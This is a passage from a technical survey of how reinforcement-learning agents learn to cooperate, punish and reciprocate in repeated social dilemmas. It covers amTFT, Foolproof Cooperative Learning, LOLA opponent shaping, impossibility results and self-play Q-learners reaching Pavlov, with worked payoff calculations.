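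When the Teacher always cooperated, the Learner learned to exploit it. When the Teacher always defected, the Learner also learned to take every coin, but much more slowly, because the Teacher reached most coins before the untrained Learner could learn anything from them. When the Teacher used amTFT, the Learner learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than they did with a defecting Teacher.

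The punishment here came within the same game, soon enough to count in training. With a discount factor of 0.98, a loss 26 steps after a theft keeps 59 percent of its undiscounted value. Unstable training prevented a similar test in Pong.

The Learner was free to find a way to cheat amTFT but did not find one. This is better evidence than the tournament gives, since no partner there tried to cheat it, but it comes from one learning method in one game.

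A teacher can also succeed while it is still learning. Morri and colleagues paired their switching agent with a partner that used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning method. In one version, they trained the agent's two policies beforehand and froze them. In the other, the agent learned both policies while playing against the partner. The table shows the two players' total reward at the end of training.

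| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | Pre-trained teacher | Teacher still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round, and the hard part is reaching it. In the Traveler's Dilemma, both players name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower one earns a bonus and the other receives a penalty, so each player wants to name a slightly lower number than the other. The improvement from 14 to 16.8 in that game is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

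By the end of training, the switching agent spent nearly all its time in its cooperative mode in all three games. Earlier, it had punished the partner and then returned to cooperation, and by the end the partner had mostly stopped triggering the punishment.

A teacher doesn't need an explicit rule for punishment. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2021) studies learners whose strategies give the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. A selfish learner repeatedly considers a small change to its strategy and adopts the change if it would earn more against the partner's current strategy.

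In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, only about 6 percent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. Most pairs cooperated when McAvoy and colleagues replaced one learner in each pair with a learner that tries to raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and to reduce the difference when one player is ahead.

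If both players start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the balancing learner tries to raise their total payoff by occasionally cooperating. Its payoff then falls below its selfish partner's, and it tries to close the gap. It can end up cooperating more often after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects. Cooperation then becomes the partner's best response, and further learning leads both players to full cooperation.

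These selfish learners have an advantage over an agent in Coins because each compares the long-run payoffs of two complete strategies, which already include the partner's retaliation. The balancing learner also has to know both players' payoffs. When McAvoy and colleagues let the learning rules evolve about as fast as the strategies, selfish learning prevailed.

### Learning algorithms in equilibrium

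A designer who chooses a learning algorithm has to consider which algorithms others will choose. In 2003, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz therefore proposed the learning equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium between learning algorithms. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain in the long run by changing its algorithm while the others keep theirs.

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, extended the definition to Markov games that players repeat indefinitely. Let $R_i$ be player $i$'s return from one play of the game. The algorithms $A^*_1,\dots,A^*_N$ form a learning equilibrium for a set of games if, for every game $g$ in the set, there is a time $T_g$ after which

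$$\mathbb{E}_{t>T_g}\big[R_i(A_i, A^*_{-i})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t>T_g}\big[R_i(A^*_i, A^*_{-i})\big]$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative algorithm $A_i$, where $A^*_{-i}$ stands for the other players' algorithms. The algorithms have to work for the whole set of games without knowing in advance which one they are playing. A strategy computed from a full description of the game, such as FolkEgal's, does not qualify.

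Their own algorithm, Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL), learns how to cooperate and how to punish at the same time. With $N$ players, each FCL agent maintains $2N+1$ Q-functions. One estimates the total reward from cooperation. For each player, another estimates what that player could earn by exploiting cooperators, and a third estimates what it could earn while the others try to hold it down. Each agent follows these rules:

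1. At exploration times, act at random. All FCL agents know these times because they share a random seed, so they don't mistake exploration for defection.
2. At other times, follow the cooperative policy, and rotate the players' roles from game to game so that everyone earns the same on average.
3. If a player departs from the cooperative policy when it should not be exploring, join the others in punishing it for $K$ games, then cooperate again.

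The agent updates all its Q-functions after every step, even during a punishment. This works because Q-learning can estimate the value of one policy from experience gathered under another. The agent can therefore punish its partner without forgetting how to cooperate.

Write $V^c$ for the payoff from cooperating, $V^d$ for the payoff from defecting on cooperators and $V^r$ for the payoff during retaliation. The number of games to punish is

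$$K = \left\lceil \frac{V^d - V^c}{V^c - V^r} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Jacq and colleagues used, a lone defector gets 0, mutual cooperation gives −1 each and mutual defection −2 each, so $K = 1$. This only just removes the gain. A player that defects once and then suffers one punishment averages −1, exactly what it would have earned by cooperating. With one more punishment its average falls to −1.33. Jacq and colleagues found that adding 1 to $K$ made FCL considerably more robust against selfish learners.

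They prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games, in which swapping the players' roles swaps their payoffs. The proof covers two kinds of deviating player. If the deviator keeps visiting every combination of state and actions, the FCL agents' Q-functions converge to the correct values. The agents then punish accurately, provided they explore rarely enough not to disrupt the punishment. If the deviator stops visiting some combinations, the FCL agents can still learn to cooperate and punish in the part of the game that remains. The deviator can't earn more there than it would by cooperating in the full game.

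These are strong conditions. Every player has to see all actions and rewards, the FCL agents have to coordinate their exploration, and only one player may deviate at a time. The guarantee also covers only the long run, so it does not limit how much an FCL agent can lose while its estimates are still poor.

Jacq and colleagues tested FCL in four matrix games and four grid games, with 20 runs of each. The grid games included Munoz de Cote and Littman's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a new game called Temptation. In Temptation, a player can step sideways to take a reward of 20 at once or go down for a reward of 40, and either way the other player loses half that amount. In all the games, selfish learners playing against FCL never scored higher than FCL did against itself.

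That result shows that exploiting FCL doesn't benefit the selfish learners, but they mostly failed to discover that cooperating would have earned them more reward. According to Morri and colleagues, FCL mostly prevents exploitation by standard learners, and brings them to cooperate only when several FCL agents play together. FCL punishes a defection in later games, after the episode in which it occurred has ended, so a standard learner may not connect the punishment to the defection.

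The exception was a three-player game in which players share, rob or poison a cake. If all three share, each gets 1/3, whereas a lone robber gets 1/2. A Q-learner facing two FCL agents learned to share. This may be because of the form of the punishment. If both FCL agents poison the cake, robbing yields −1/2 and sharing yields 0, so even a learner that ignores the past does better by sharing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a punished learner does better by defecting.

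### Detecting a partner's learning rule

In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton and Riché start from the designers' point of view. Each designer submits a learning algorithm, and the designer's payoff is the average reward the algorithm earns in the long run. The designers agree beforehand on a welfare function, such as the sum of rewards, that defines cooperation.

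Clifton and Riché's theorem assumes that each agent can verify whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. The agents divide time into blocks. They improve the cooperative policy at the start of each block and use it for the rest. If one agent deviates, the other spends the next block learning and applying a punishing policy, then returns to cooperation. The share of total time spent learning must shrink toward zero. Clifton and Riché conclude that the two agents' algorithms form a learning equilibrium and converge to a policy pair that is at least locally optimal for welfare.

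The proof seems to have a gap. It caps the partner's payoff at the cooperative payoff in any block where the agent cooperates, but a partner that defects during that block can earn more. One block of punishment may not cancel that gain. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5.5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner could defect for a whole block, be punished for a block and then defect again. If the blocks were about equally long, it would average 3.25, compared with 3 for cooperating. Jacq and colleagues' formula would require two blocks of punishment here, which would lower the average to 2.5.

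In practice an agent can't see its partner's learning algorithm, so Clifton and Riché's L-TFT agent infers it from the partner's actions. It keeps one estimate of how the partner's policy would have changed if the partner were learning to cooperate, and another that is fitted to the partner's recent actions. It then draws 50 random samples from the last 200 observations and compares how well the two estimates fit each sample. If the cooperative estimate fits clearly worse, the agent punishes the partner for one episode.

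Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, although Clifton and Riché had to tune the training carefully. For example, if a partner took a different but equally good route to a coin, the test could wrongly classify this as defection, as grim trigger did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament. Clifton and Riché avoided this by keeping the policies partly random.

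L-TFT punished a selfish learner but did not teach it to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two ended in mutual defection. In Coins, the selfish learner earned less than it would have with another selfish learner, but L-TFT's own rewards were very low. The difference from amTFT probably comes from the timing of the punishment. amTFT punished within the game in which the Learner had stolen a coin, whereas L-TFT waited until it had detected a defection and then punished for a whole episode. A selfish learner that credits actions only with rewards from the same episode would not connect the punishment to its defection.

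### Learning to reciprocate

The agents so far switch between cooperating and punishing by a rule that their designers wrote. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead gave an agent a reward for treating others as they treat it, and let it learn how. Their experiments involve two kinds of agent. An "innovator" learns to maximize its own reward. An "imitator" also receives an internal reward for matching the innovator's niceness:

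$$r_{\text{int}} = -\big(N(\text{imitator}) - N(\text{innovator})\big)^2.$$

In one version, Eccles and colleagues defined niceness by hand for each game. In the other, a neural network learned to estimate it. The niceness of the innovator's action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q$ and $V$ predict the imitator's future reward with and without knowledge of the action. This measures how much the action helps or harms the imitator, whereas amTFT's debit measures how much the partner gains. An imitator would therefore answer a spiteful act that amTFT ignores.

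$N$ adds up the niceness of an agent's past actions, discounting older ones. The discount controls how quickly the imitator forgives. Eccles and colleagues note that the imitator has to respond within the same episode, or the innovator can't adapt to the response.

In Coins, the network learned to give an average value of −0.35 to actions that took the imitator's coins, and almost exactly zero to actions that took the innovator's own coins or none. It also gave low values to steps toward an imitator's coin. Pairs with an imitator earned more in total than selfish pairs, and the players took fewer of each other's coins, but they did not reach the nearly perfect cooperation that amTFT had produced. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT teaches better because it switches between two sharply different policies, which gives the learner a clearer signal.

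Their method is easier to use in larger games, where it may be impossible to simulate the future or define a single cooperative policy. They tested it with one innovator and four imitators in Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. The group with imitators earned much more than five selfish agents. In a typical game, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined in.

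In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that loses all its apples never recovers. Agents that picked apples at an even rate would have a sustainability score of 0.5, but selfish agents scored only 0.1. The groups with imitators also exhausted the apples early in training. Later, as the imitators learned to match how sustainably the innovator picked, the groups' rewards rose again.

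Eccles and colleagues tested whether reciprocity was still necessary after training. They put several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean the river in Cleanup without any imitators, and let them continue learning. The copies soon stopped cleaning, because their cooperation had depended on how the imitators responded.

The learned signal was fairly weak, however. Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict the agents' actions in Cleanup and used it to measure how strongly one agent influenced another. The innovator's influence on an imitator was 0.97 with the handmade measure of niceness but only 0.35 with the learned one, compared with 0.27 among selfish agents. The learned version also requires a symmetric game, because the imitator applies estimates from the innovator's actions to its own.

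### Shaping the partner's learning

An agent can also account for its partner's learning when it updates its own policy, an approach called opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters $\theta_1$ to increase its value $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, as though the partner's parameters $\theta_2$ would stay the same. A LOLA agent assumes that the partner is about to take an ordinary learning step of its own:

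$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the partner's learning rate. It then adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase

$$V^1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2(\theta_1)\big).$$

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that the partner's learning step, $\Delta\theta_2$, depends on the agent's own parameters, $\theta_1$. The agent differentiates through this step, so its update accounts for how its own policy affects what the partner will learn.

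A simplified Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can lead to tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. Let the agent cooperate with probability $c$ after its partner has cooperated and $d$ after its partner has defected, and let the partner cooperate with probability $y$ in every round. The agent then cooperates in a fraction $x = d + (c-d)y$ of all rounds, and the average rewards are

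$$V^1 = 1 + 3y - x, \qquad V^2 = 1 + 3x - y.$$

The partner's learning step is

$$\Delta y = \eta\,\frac{\partial V^2}{\partial y} = \eta\,\big[3(c-d) - 1\big].$$

The partner becomes more cooperative only if $c-d$ is greater than 1/3, that is, if the agent's behavior depends strongly enough on the partner's. An ordinary learner ignores this effect. It accounts only for the reward it loses by cooperating, so it lowers both $c$ and $d$. The next table compares the two kinds of update when $c$, $d$ and $y$ all start at 0.5 and $\eta = 0.1$.

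| | Gradient for $c$ | Gradient for $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| LOLA | +0.5 | −1.5 |

LOLA makes the agent more likely to reward cooperation and less likely to tolerate defection, which moves it toward tit-for-tat. The result depends on how fast the partner learns. If $\eta$ were below 0.05, the expected change in the partner would be too small to make up for the reward the agent loses by cooperating, and $c$ would fall as well.

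According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, two LOLA agents in the full repeated game learn to copy each other's previous move with high probability. They therefore punish a defection and return to cooperation once the partner does. Neither agent was rewarded for helping the other or given separate policies for cooperating and punishing. But with a strategy close to tit-for-tat, a mistake can lead to a long run of retaliation.

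An agent shapes its partner to increase its own reward, so the resulting cooperation need not be fair. In the simplified game, an agent with $d = 0$ could lower $c$ to just above 1/3 and its partner would still learn to cooperate. The agent would average almost 3.67 and the partner barely more than 1. The folk theorem permits the same one-sided arrangement.

LOLA's assumption about its partner is also wrong when both agents use LOLA. Each tries to shape the other as if it were an ordinary learner, without accounting for the other's attempt to do the same. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" and notes that LOLA can move away from stable points where ordinary learners would stay. The COLA method tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another correction, stable opponent shaping, which combines LOLA with a more stable update and has strong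 convergence guarantees.

Convergence alone is not enough reason for a designer to use the method. Clifton and Riché point out that stable opponent shaping guarantees neither that the point it reaches is good for the players' total welfare nor that the algorithms form a learning equilibrium. Without such an equilibrium, one designer might gain by submitting a different algorithm.

LOLA also needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them, and it assumes that the partner learns by following a gradient. Morri and colleagues cite a more recent study, by Meulemans and colleagues in 2025, in which agents account for and shape how others learn, including in Markov social dilemmas. Morri and colleagues' own agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action without modeling the partner's parameters or learning rule.

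### Partners that no algorithm can handle

All these results concern particular partners. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner that would cooperate with some fixed strategy.

Their first example uses grim trigger. A learner has two actions, and its partner may be either of two types. One type cooperates as long as the learner always chooses the first action, and the other as long as it always chooses the second. The learner gets 2 per round while the partner cooperates, but a single wrong choice reduces this to 1 per round forever. The learner can't know which type it faces before its first move, so it has to guess and averages 1.5 per round. Always choosing the action its partner requires would have earned it 2.

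Loftin and Oliehoek call this shortfall adaptive regret. For a learner using strategy $\pi$ against a partner using $\phi$, it is

$$\max_{e\in E} V(e,\phi) - V(\pi,\phi),$$

where $E$ is a set of fixed strategies that the learner could have followed from the beginning and $V$ is the long-run average reward. The partner's behavior in the first term is its response to $e$, so the comparison includes any punishment that the learner could have avoided.

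Some algorithms eliminate this regret if the partner is "flexible", meaning that the learner can test a fixed strategy for a certain number of rounds and reliably estimate its long-run reward, whatever happened earlier. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, amTFT is flexible because its punishment phases have limited length. If amTFT's punishment grew longer after every relapse, it could lose this property, and a learner would need ever longer tests to find out that cooperation brings more reward.

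CCC is inflexible because it judges the partner by its own average reward since the start. With a threshold of 2.7, if both players have defected for 1,000 rounds, a learner that starts to cooperate has to continue for about 1,300 rounds, earning nothing, before CCC cooperates in return. After 10,000 rounds of defection, it would have to continue for about 13,000. A learner that gave up sooner would wrongly learn that cooperation never works.

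CCC does satisfy a weaker condition, at least for a learner choosing between always cooperating and always defecting. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner "open-ended" if a learner that commits to a fixed strategy forever will eventually earn the same average from it, whatever happened before. Past mistakes then have no permanent effect. They prove that even this is not enough. For any number of actions $N \ge 3$, there is a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which, for every learning algorithm, some open-ended partner causes an adaptive regret of at least

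$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\epsilon\right]^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ can be as small as desired. The bound is close to 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The partner does this by steadily increasing how long the learner must stick to one action before the partner settles down. A learner that eventually stops exploring may commit to the wrong action before it learns the value of the right one, while a learner that never stops exploring may never stay with the right action for long enough.

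The proof uses a pure coordination game, in which the learner scores whenever both players choose the same action. The game offers no temptation to defect, so the difficulty comes entirely from the partner's adaptation. The theorem means that any guarantee of success has to assume something about how the partner adapts. It does not rule out success with most partners, or with those that real designers are likely to build.

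Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, look for such an assumption in a population of agents that already cooperate with one another. They require each agent to do nearly as well as the best single action would have done against its partner's actual moves. They also require any two agents to do nearly as well together as in some efficient equilibrium of a single round. A newcomer that knows only that the population meets these requirements can still fail to cooperate with it, because the population may rely on arbitrary conventions.

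A newcomer that can watch members of the population play needs far fewer examples to learn to cooperate than to copy them completely. It imitates a member until play approximates an efficient outcome, then commits to a strategy that gives the partner no reason to change, except to something better.

Their first requirement rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who has cooperated throughout can see in hindsight that it would have earned more by defecting each time its partner cooperated. Loftin and colleagues observe that mutual defection is the only outcome in which neither player has this kind of regret. The comparison holds the partner's moves fixed, so it leaves out the retaliation that defecting would have provoked. A learner that judges its actions this way will therefore not respond to a threat.

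## Does ordinary self-play find such threats unaided?

The agents described so far had help in learning to reciprocate. Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote amTFT's switching rule themselves, Eccles and colleagues rewarded their imitators for matching the innovator, and LOLA agents model how their partner learns. Two selfish learners that can remember each other's actions could in principle discover by trial and error, without such help, that defection brings punishment and that punishing is worthwhile.

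In experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one kind of learner settled on mutual defection, while another learned the cooperative strategy Pavlov when it started from the right point.

### Learners that settled on defection

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of learners with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Each learner remembered only both players' actions from the previous round, which is enough for tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov. The game ended with probability 0.05 after each round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average.

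Each player received 0 if both defected and 1 if both cooperated. A lone defector received $w$, and the other player lost $1.5w$. Every game started as though both players had just cooperated, the most favorable start possible. Even so, the learners cooperated reliably only when there was no dilemma under the payoffs.

Lerer and Peysakhovich give the condition for this as $w < 0$, where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. They say the same of $w = 0.5$ in a caption, but this doesn't fit the stated payoffs. With $w = 0.5$, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0.5 if the partner cooperates, but cooperating earns −0.75 and defecting earns 0 if the partner defects. That is a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round. The players don't need a threat in either case.

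The learners failed even though they were patient enough for threats to work. With $w = 1.5$, grim trigger deters defection at any discount factor above 1/3, and the game continued with probability 0.95. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that people do learn to cooperate in laboratory games with parameters like these.

### Why defection attracts more starting points

Memory makes threats possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and training can end there or at cooperation sustained by threats. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to that outcome. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that constant defection often has a larger basin than any policy that maintains cooperation.

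To see why, suppose $w = 1.5$ and both learners start by cooperating half the time in every situation. Cooperating earns −0.625 per round on average, and defecting earns 0.75. The partner's next action doesn't depend on what the learner does now, so defecting doesn't reduce the learner's later rewards. Each learner therefore becomes less cooperative in all four situations.

A learner gains from cooperating only if its partner already reciprocates strongly, meaning that the partner is much more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after the learner defects. While both players still cooperate half the time overall, these two probabilities must differ by more than 0.61 for the later gain to outweigh the immediate loss of 1.375. The two probabilities start out equal, and learning pushes both players toward defection before either has a reason to reciprocate.

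Evolution can escape this trap more easily. A tit-for-tat player in a population of defectors loses only the first round against each of them and gains for many rounds whenever it meets another tit-for-tat player, so a few such players can spread. A learner in a fixed pair has no one else to meet, so it gains nothing by starting to reciprocate while its partner still defects, and it loses the rounds in which it cooperates.

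McAvoy and colleagues' selfish learners also rarely reached mutual cooperation. They used a learning rule other than REINFORCE, so the difficulty does not come from REINFORCE alone.

### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the expected long-term reward of each action. Each agent learned independently and treated the other as part of the environment.

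In the game Gathering, players earn 1 point for each apple and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly and hits removed the rival for a long time. They fired less if apples were plentiful or removals were short. When an agent's use of the beam changed during training, it almost always increased.

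Leibo and colleagues then matched agents from the peaceful settings with agents from the aggressive ones, and the resulting payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt the same prey, and both earn a reward if they are close enough when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more when the shared reward was larger or when they could share it from further apart.

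In both games, cooperation depended on how much the agents could gain from conflict or from hunting together. The experiment could hardly have produced a threat like tit-for-tat, because each agent acted only on what it could currently see. The result shows when conflict arises among learners without memory, but not what learners with memory would do.

### Q-learning against a copy

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that learners with one round of memory can move from mutual defection to Pavlov. The two players share a table of eight Q-values, one for each combination of the last round's outcome and the next action. Each player reads the table from its own point of view, so if you cooperated and your partner defected, the last round is "CD" for you and "DC" for your partner.

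Most of the time, each player takes the greedy action, the one with the higher value in the table. With probability $\epsilon$ it explores by taking the other. Write $\pi$ for this policy and $r_{a,a'}$ for the reward of a player that takes action $a$ while its partner takes $a'$. When learning has settled, the table must satisfy the self-play Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\,r_{a,a'} + \delta\,\max_{b} Q\big((a,a'),b\big)\Big].$$

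In an ordinary single-agent problem, the environment stays the same while the agent learns. In self-play, the table also determines what the partner does, so any change to it changes the problem both players face. A fixed point is a table whose greedy actions are still the best when the partner follows them too, and there can be several such tables.

According to Bertrand and colleagues, Usui and Ueda showed in 2021 that only three symmetric policies can be fixed points. The table compares these three with an alternating policy, which Bertrand and colleagues call "lose-shift". The learners pass through lose-shift, but it is not a fixed point.

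| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Pavlov | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only one defected | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

According to Bertrand and colleagues, Banchio and Mantegazza studied Q-learning without memory and found no equilibrium where cooperating has a higher value than defecting. In some settings, the two actions have equal value at equilibrium, so the players cooperate part of the time, but no threat sustains this cooperation.

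Tit-for-tat is missing for the same reason that it is usually not subgame-perfect. In most of their experiments, Bertrand and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6 and payoffs that depend on a number $g$ between 1 and 2. Mutual cooperation pays $2g$, mutual defection 2, a lone defector $2+g$ and its victim $g$. With $g = 1.8$, these payoffs are 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8.

With these payoffs, forgiving a tit-for-tat partner's defection is worth 9 and retaliating is worth 7.625, so a greedy player with an accurate table of these values would forgive and stop playing tit-for-tat.

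### The discount condition for Pavlov

Pavlov is a fixed point only if the players are patient enough, and Bertrand and colleagues print this condition in two incompatible forms. The right one follows from the earlier test of Pavlov, which compared cooperating with defecting once and being punished for one round. In general form, cooperation is better if

$$r_{CC} + \delta r_{CC} > r_{DC} + \delta r_{DD}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta > \frac{r_{DC}-r_{CC}}{r_{CC}-r_{DD}}.$$

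This matches their formal statement and its proof. A later sentence has $r_{DC}-r_{DD}$ in the numerator, which must be a slip. A lone defector earns more than a mutual cooperator, so this fraction is always greater than 1, and no discount factor could satisfy the condition.

With $g = 1.8$, the correct threshold for the discount factor is $0.2/1.6 = 0.125$, so 0.6 is more than enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1, so the theorems about reaching Pavlov don't apply to that game.

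### From defection to Pavlov

Theorem 3.2 covers players who never explore. Both start with a policy of defecting in every situation, and both defected in the previous round. They still reach the Pavlov strategy if their initial table overestimates the value of cooperation, but not by too much.

Write $Q(DD,C)$ for the value of cooperating after mutual defection, and so on. The main conditions on the initial values are

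$$\frac{r_{DD}}{1-\delta} < Q(DD,C) < \frac{r_{CC}}{1-\delta}-\frac{r_{CC}-r_{DD}}{1-\delta^2} < Q(CC,C) < \frac{r_{CC}}{1-\delta}.$$

In the example, the three bounds are 5, 6.5 and 9. $Q(DD,D)$ must also start below $Q(CC,C)$. The following values satisfy all the conditions.

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperated | 7.5 | 8 |

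After every round, the learning rule moves the value of the chosen action a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the way toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. With $\alpha = 0.1$, learning goes through three phases.

At first, both players defect. Mutual defection forever is worth only 5, so their estimate of 7 for defecting gradually falls. They never cooperate during this time, so their estimate for cooperating stays at 6. After 17 rounds, the estimate for defecting drops below 6, and both players switch to cooperation together.

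The players have now cooperated once, but in the table, defecting after mutual cooperation still has a higher estimated value than cooperating, 8 versus 7.5. They therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If this continued forever, defecting after mutual cooperation would be worth 6.5, so the estimate of 8 falls toward that figure. After three alternations it has dropped to 7.42, below the 7.5 for cooperating.

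In the last phase, the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation, so they now play Pavlov. Cooperating forever is worth 9, so the estimate of 7.5 rises and the players have no reason to switch again.

If $Q(DD,C)$ started below 5, the value of defecting would never fall far enough for the players to stop defecting. If $Q(CC,C)$ started below 6.5, they would get stuck alternating. In their simulations, Bertrand and colleagues found that the players did not learn Pavlov when any one of the conditions failed. They also show that the length of each phase is proportional to $1/\alpha$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first phase in the example would last 173 rounds.

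In the proof, the players share a table and never explore, so they always choose the same action. Neither ever defects alone, so they never learn to punish a lone defection, which is the experience that makes threats matter. Pavlov's punishment is in the final table only because the players started out defecting in every situation, and nothing that happened led them to change that part of their policy.

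### What exploration adds

Exploration sometimes leads one player to defect while the other cooperates, so the players can learn how to respond. If both use Pavlov and exploration is rare, defecting after such a lone defection is worth about 7.4, and cooperating is worth about 6.24. The players can then learn from experience that punishing a lone defection is worthwhile.

Theorem 3.3 extends the result to this case, with a weaker conclusion. Under the same conditions on the initial values, and with little enough exploration for Pavlov to be a fixed point, suppose that

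$$\alpha \le \frac{C\log(1/\epsilon)}{\log(1/p)},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Then with probability at least $1-p$, the players reach either Pavlov or the alternating policy within a time proportional to $1/\alpha$. To be more certain of success, the designer has to choose a lower learning rate.

The proof bounds the effect of exploration. A single update can change a value by at most $\alpha\Delta/(1-\delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. If the players explore only a few times during a phase, these changes are small enough that the table develops much as it would without exploration.

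Bertrand and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about convergence to Pavlov, but the alternating policy is a much poorer outcome. In the example, it earns an average of 2.8 per round, compared with 3.6 for cooperation. It also contains no threat that protects cooperation, since the players defect after every round of mutual cooperation. The players should eventually leave this policy because it is not a fixed point, but the proof allows them to fall back into always defecting and then start alternating again.

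The experiments are more encouraging. For each combination of learning rate and exploration rate, Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds from optimistic starting values. The players cooperated more often when both rates were low. With an exploration rate of 0.01, learning looked almost the same as without exploration, but at 0.2 the players never learned to cooperate.

Bertrand and colleagues attribute the failure at an exploration rate of 0.2 to Pavlov no longer being a fixed point, but by their own formula it remains one up to a rate of about 0.255. The formula does show that exploration makes cooperation less attractive. After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 0.76 more than defecting if nobody explores, but only 0.12 more at a rate of 0.2. At that rate, at least one player explores in 36 percent of rounds, so random errors in the estimates could easily reverse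 such a small difference.

### Where optimistic values could come from

A programmer can choose any initial values for a table but can't set them directly in a neural network, so Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the network against a random partner. Defection is the best response to such a partner. Because the partner cooperates half the time, defection also earns more than it will later.

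With $g = 1.8$ and a discount factor of 0.6, a table trained in this way would value defecting at 7.25 and cooperating at 7.05 in every situation. These values don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, since $Q(DD,C)$ should be below 6.5. But if we apply the learning rule to them with a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, the players switch to cooperation after three rounds and reach Pavlov after nine. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a plausible history of training can produce values that are optimistic enough.

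Bertrand and colleagues tested this with deep Q-networks. They trained a network against a random partner, then against itself, while reducing exploration from 0.5 to 0.01. In the five runs they show, the network switched from always defecting to playing Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps.

The network learned in a different order from the table, though. It first learned to cooperate after a lone defection, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and learned to punish lone defections last. It learned this punishment rather than keeping it from the starting policy, so the result is better evidence than Theorem 3.2 that learners can discover a threat. Five runs of one network in one small game are still limited evidence. The paper is also inconsistent about the discount factor, which is 0.6 for all experiments in the main text but 0.8 in the list of network settings.

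### Two players with separate tables

The proofs require both players to share a table, which Bertrand and colleagues call the major limitation of their analysis. In the example, the players switched to cooperation in the same round because they were using the same table.

Suppose instead that each player has its own table, and that player A's initial value for cooperating after mutual defection is 6.1 rather than 6. A would switch after 15 rounds, while B would not be due to switch until after 17. A would then cooperate alone and earn 1.8, whereas its first attempt at cooperation earned 3.6 with a shared table. B would earn 3.8 by defecting, which would normally raise its estimate of defection's value and delay its switch. Separate tables also let the players learn different policies, which a shared table rules out.

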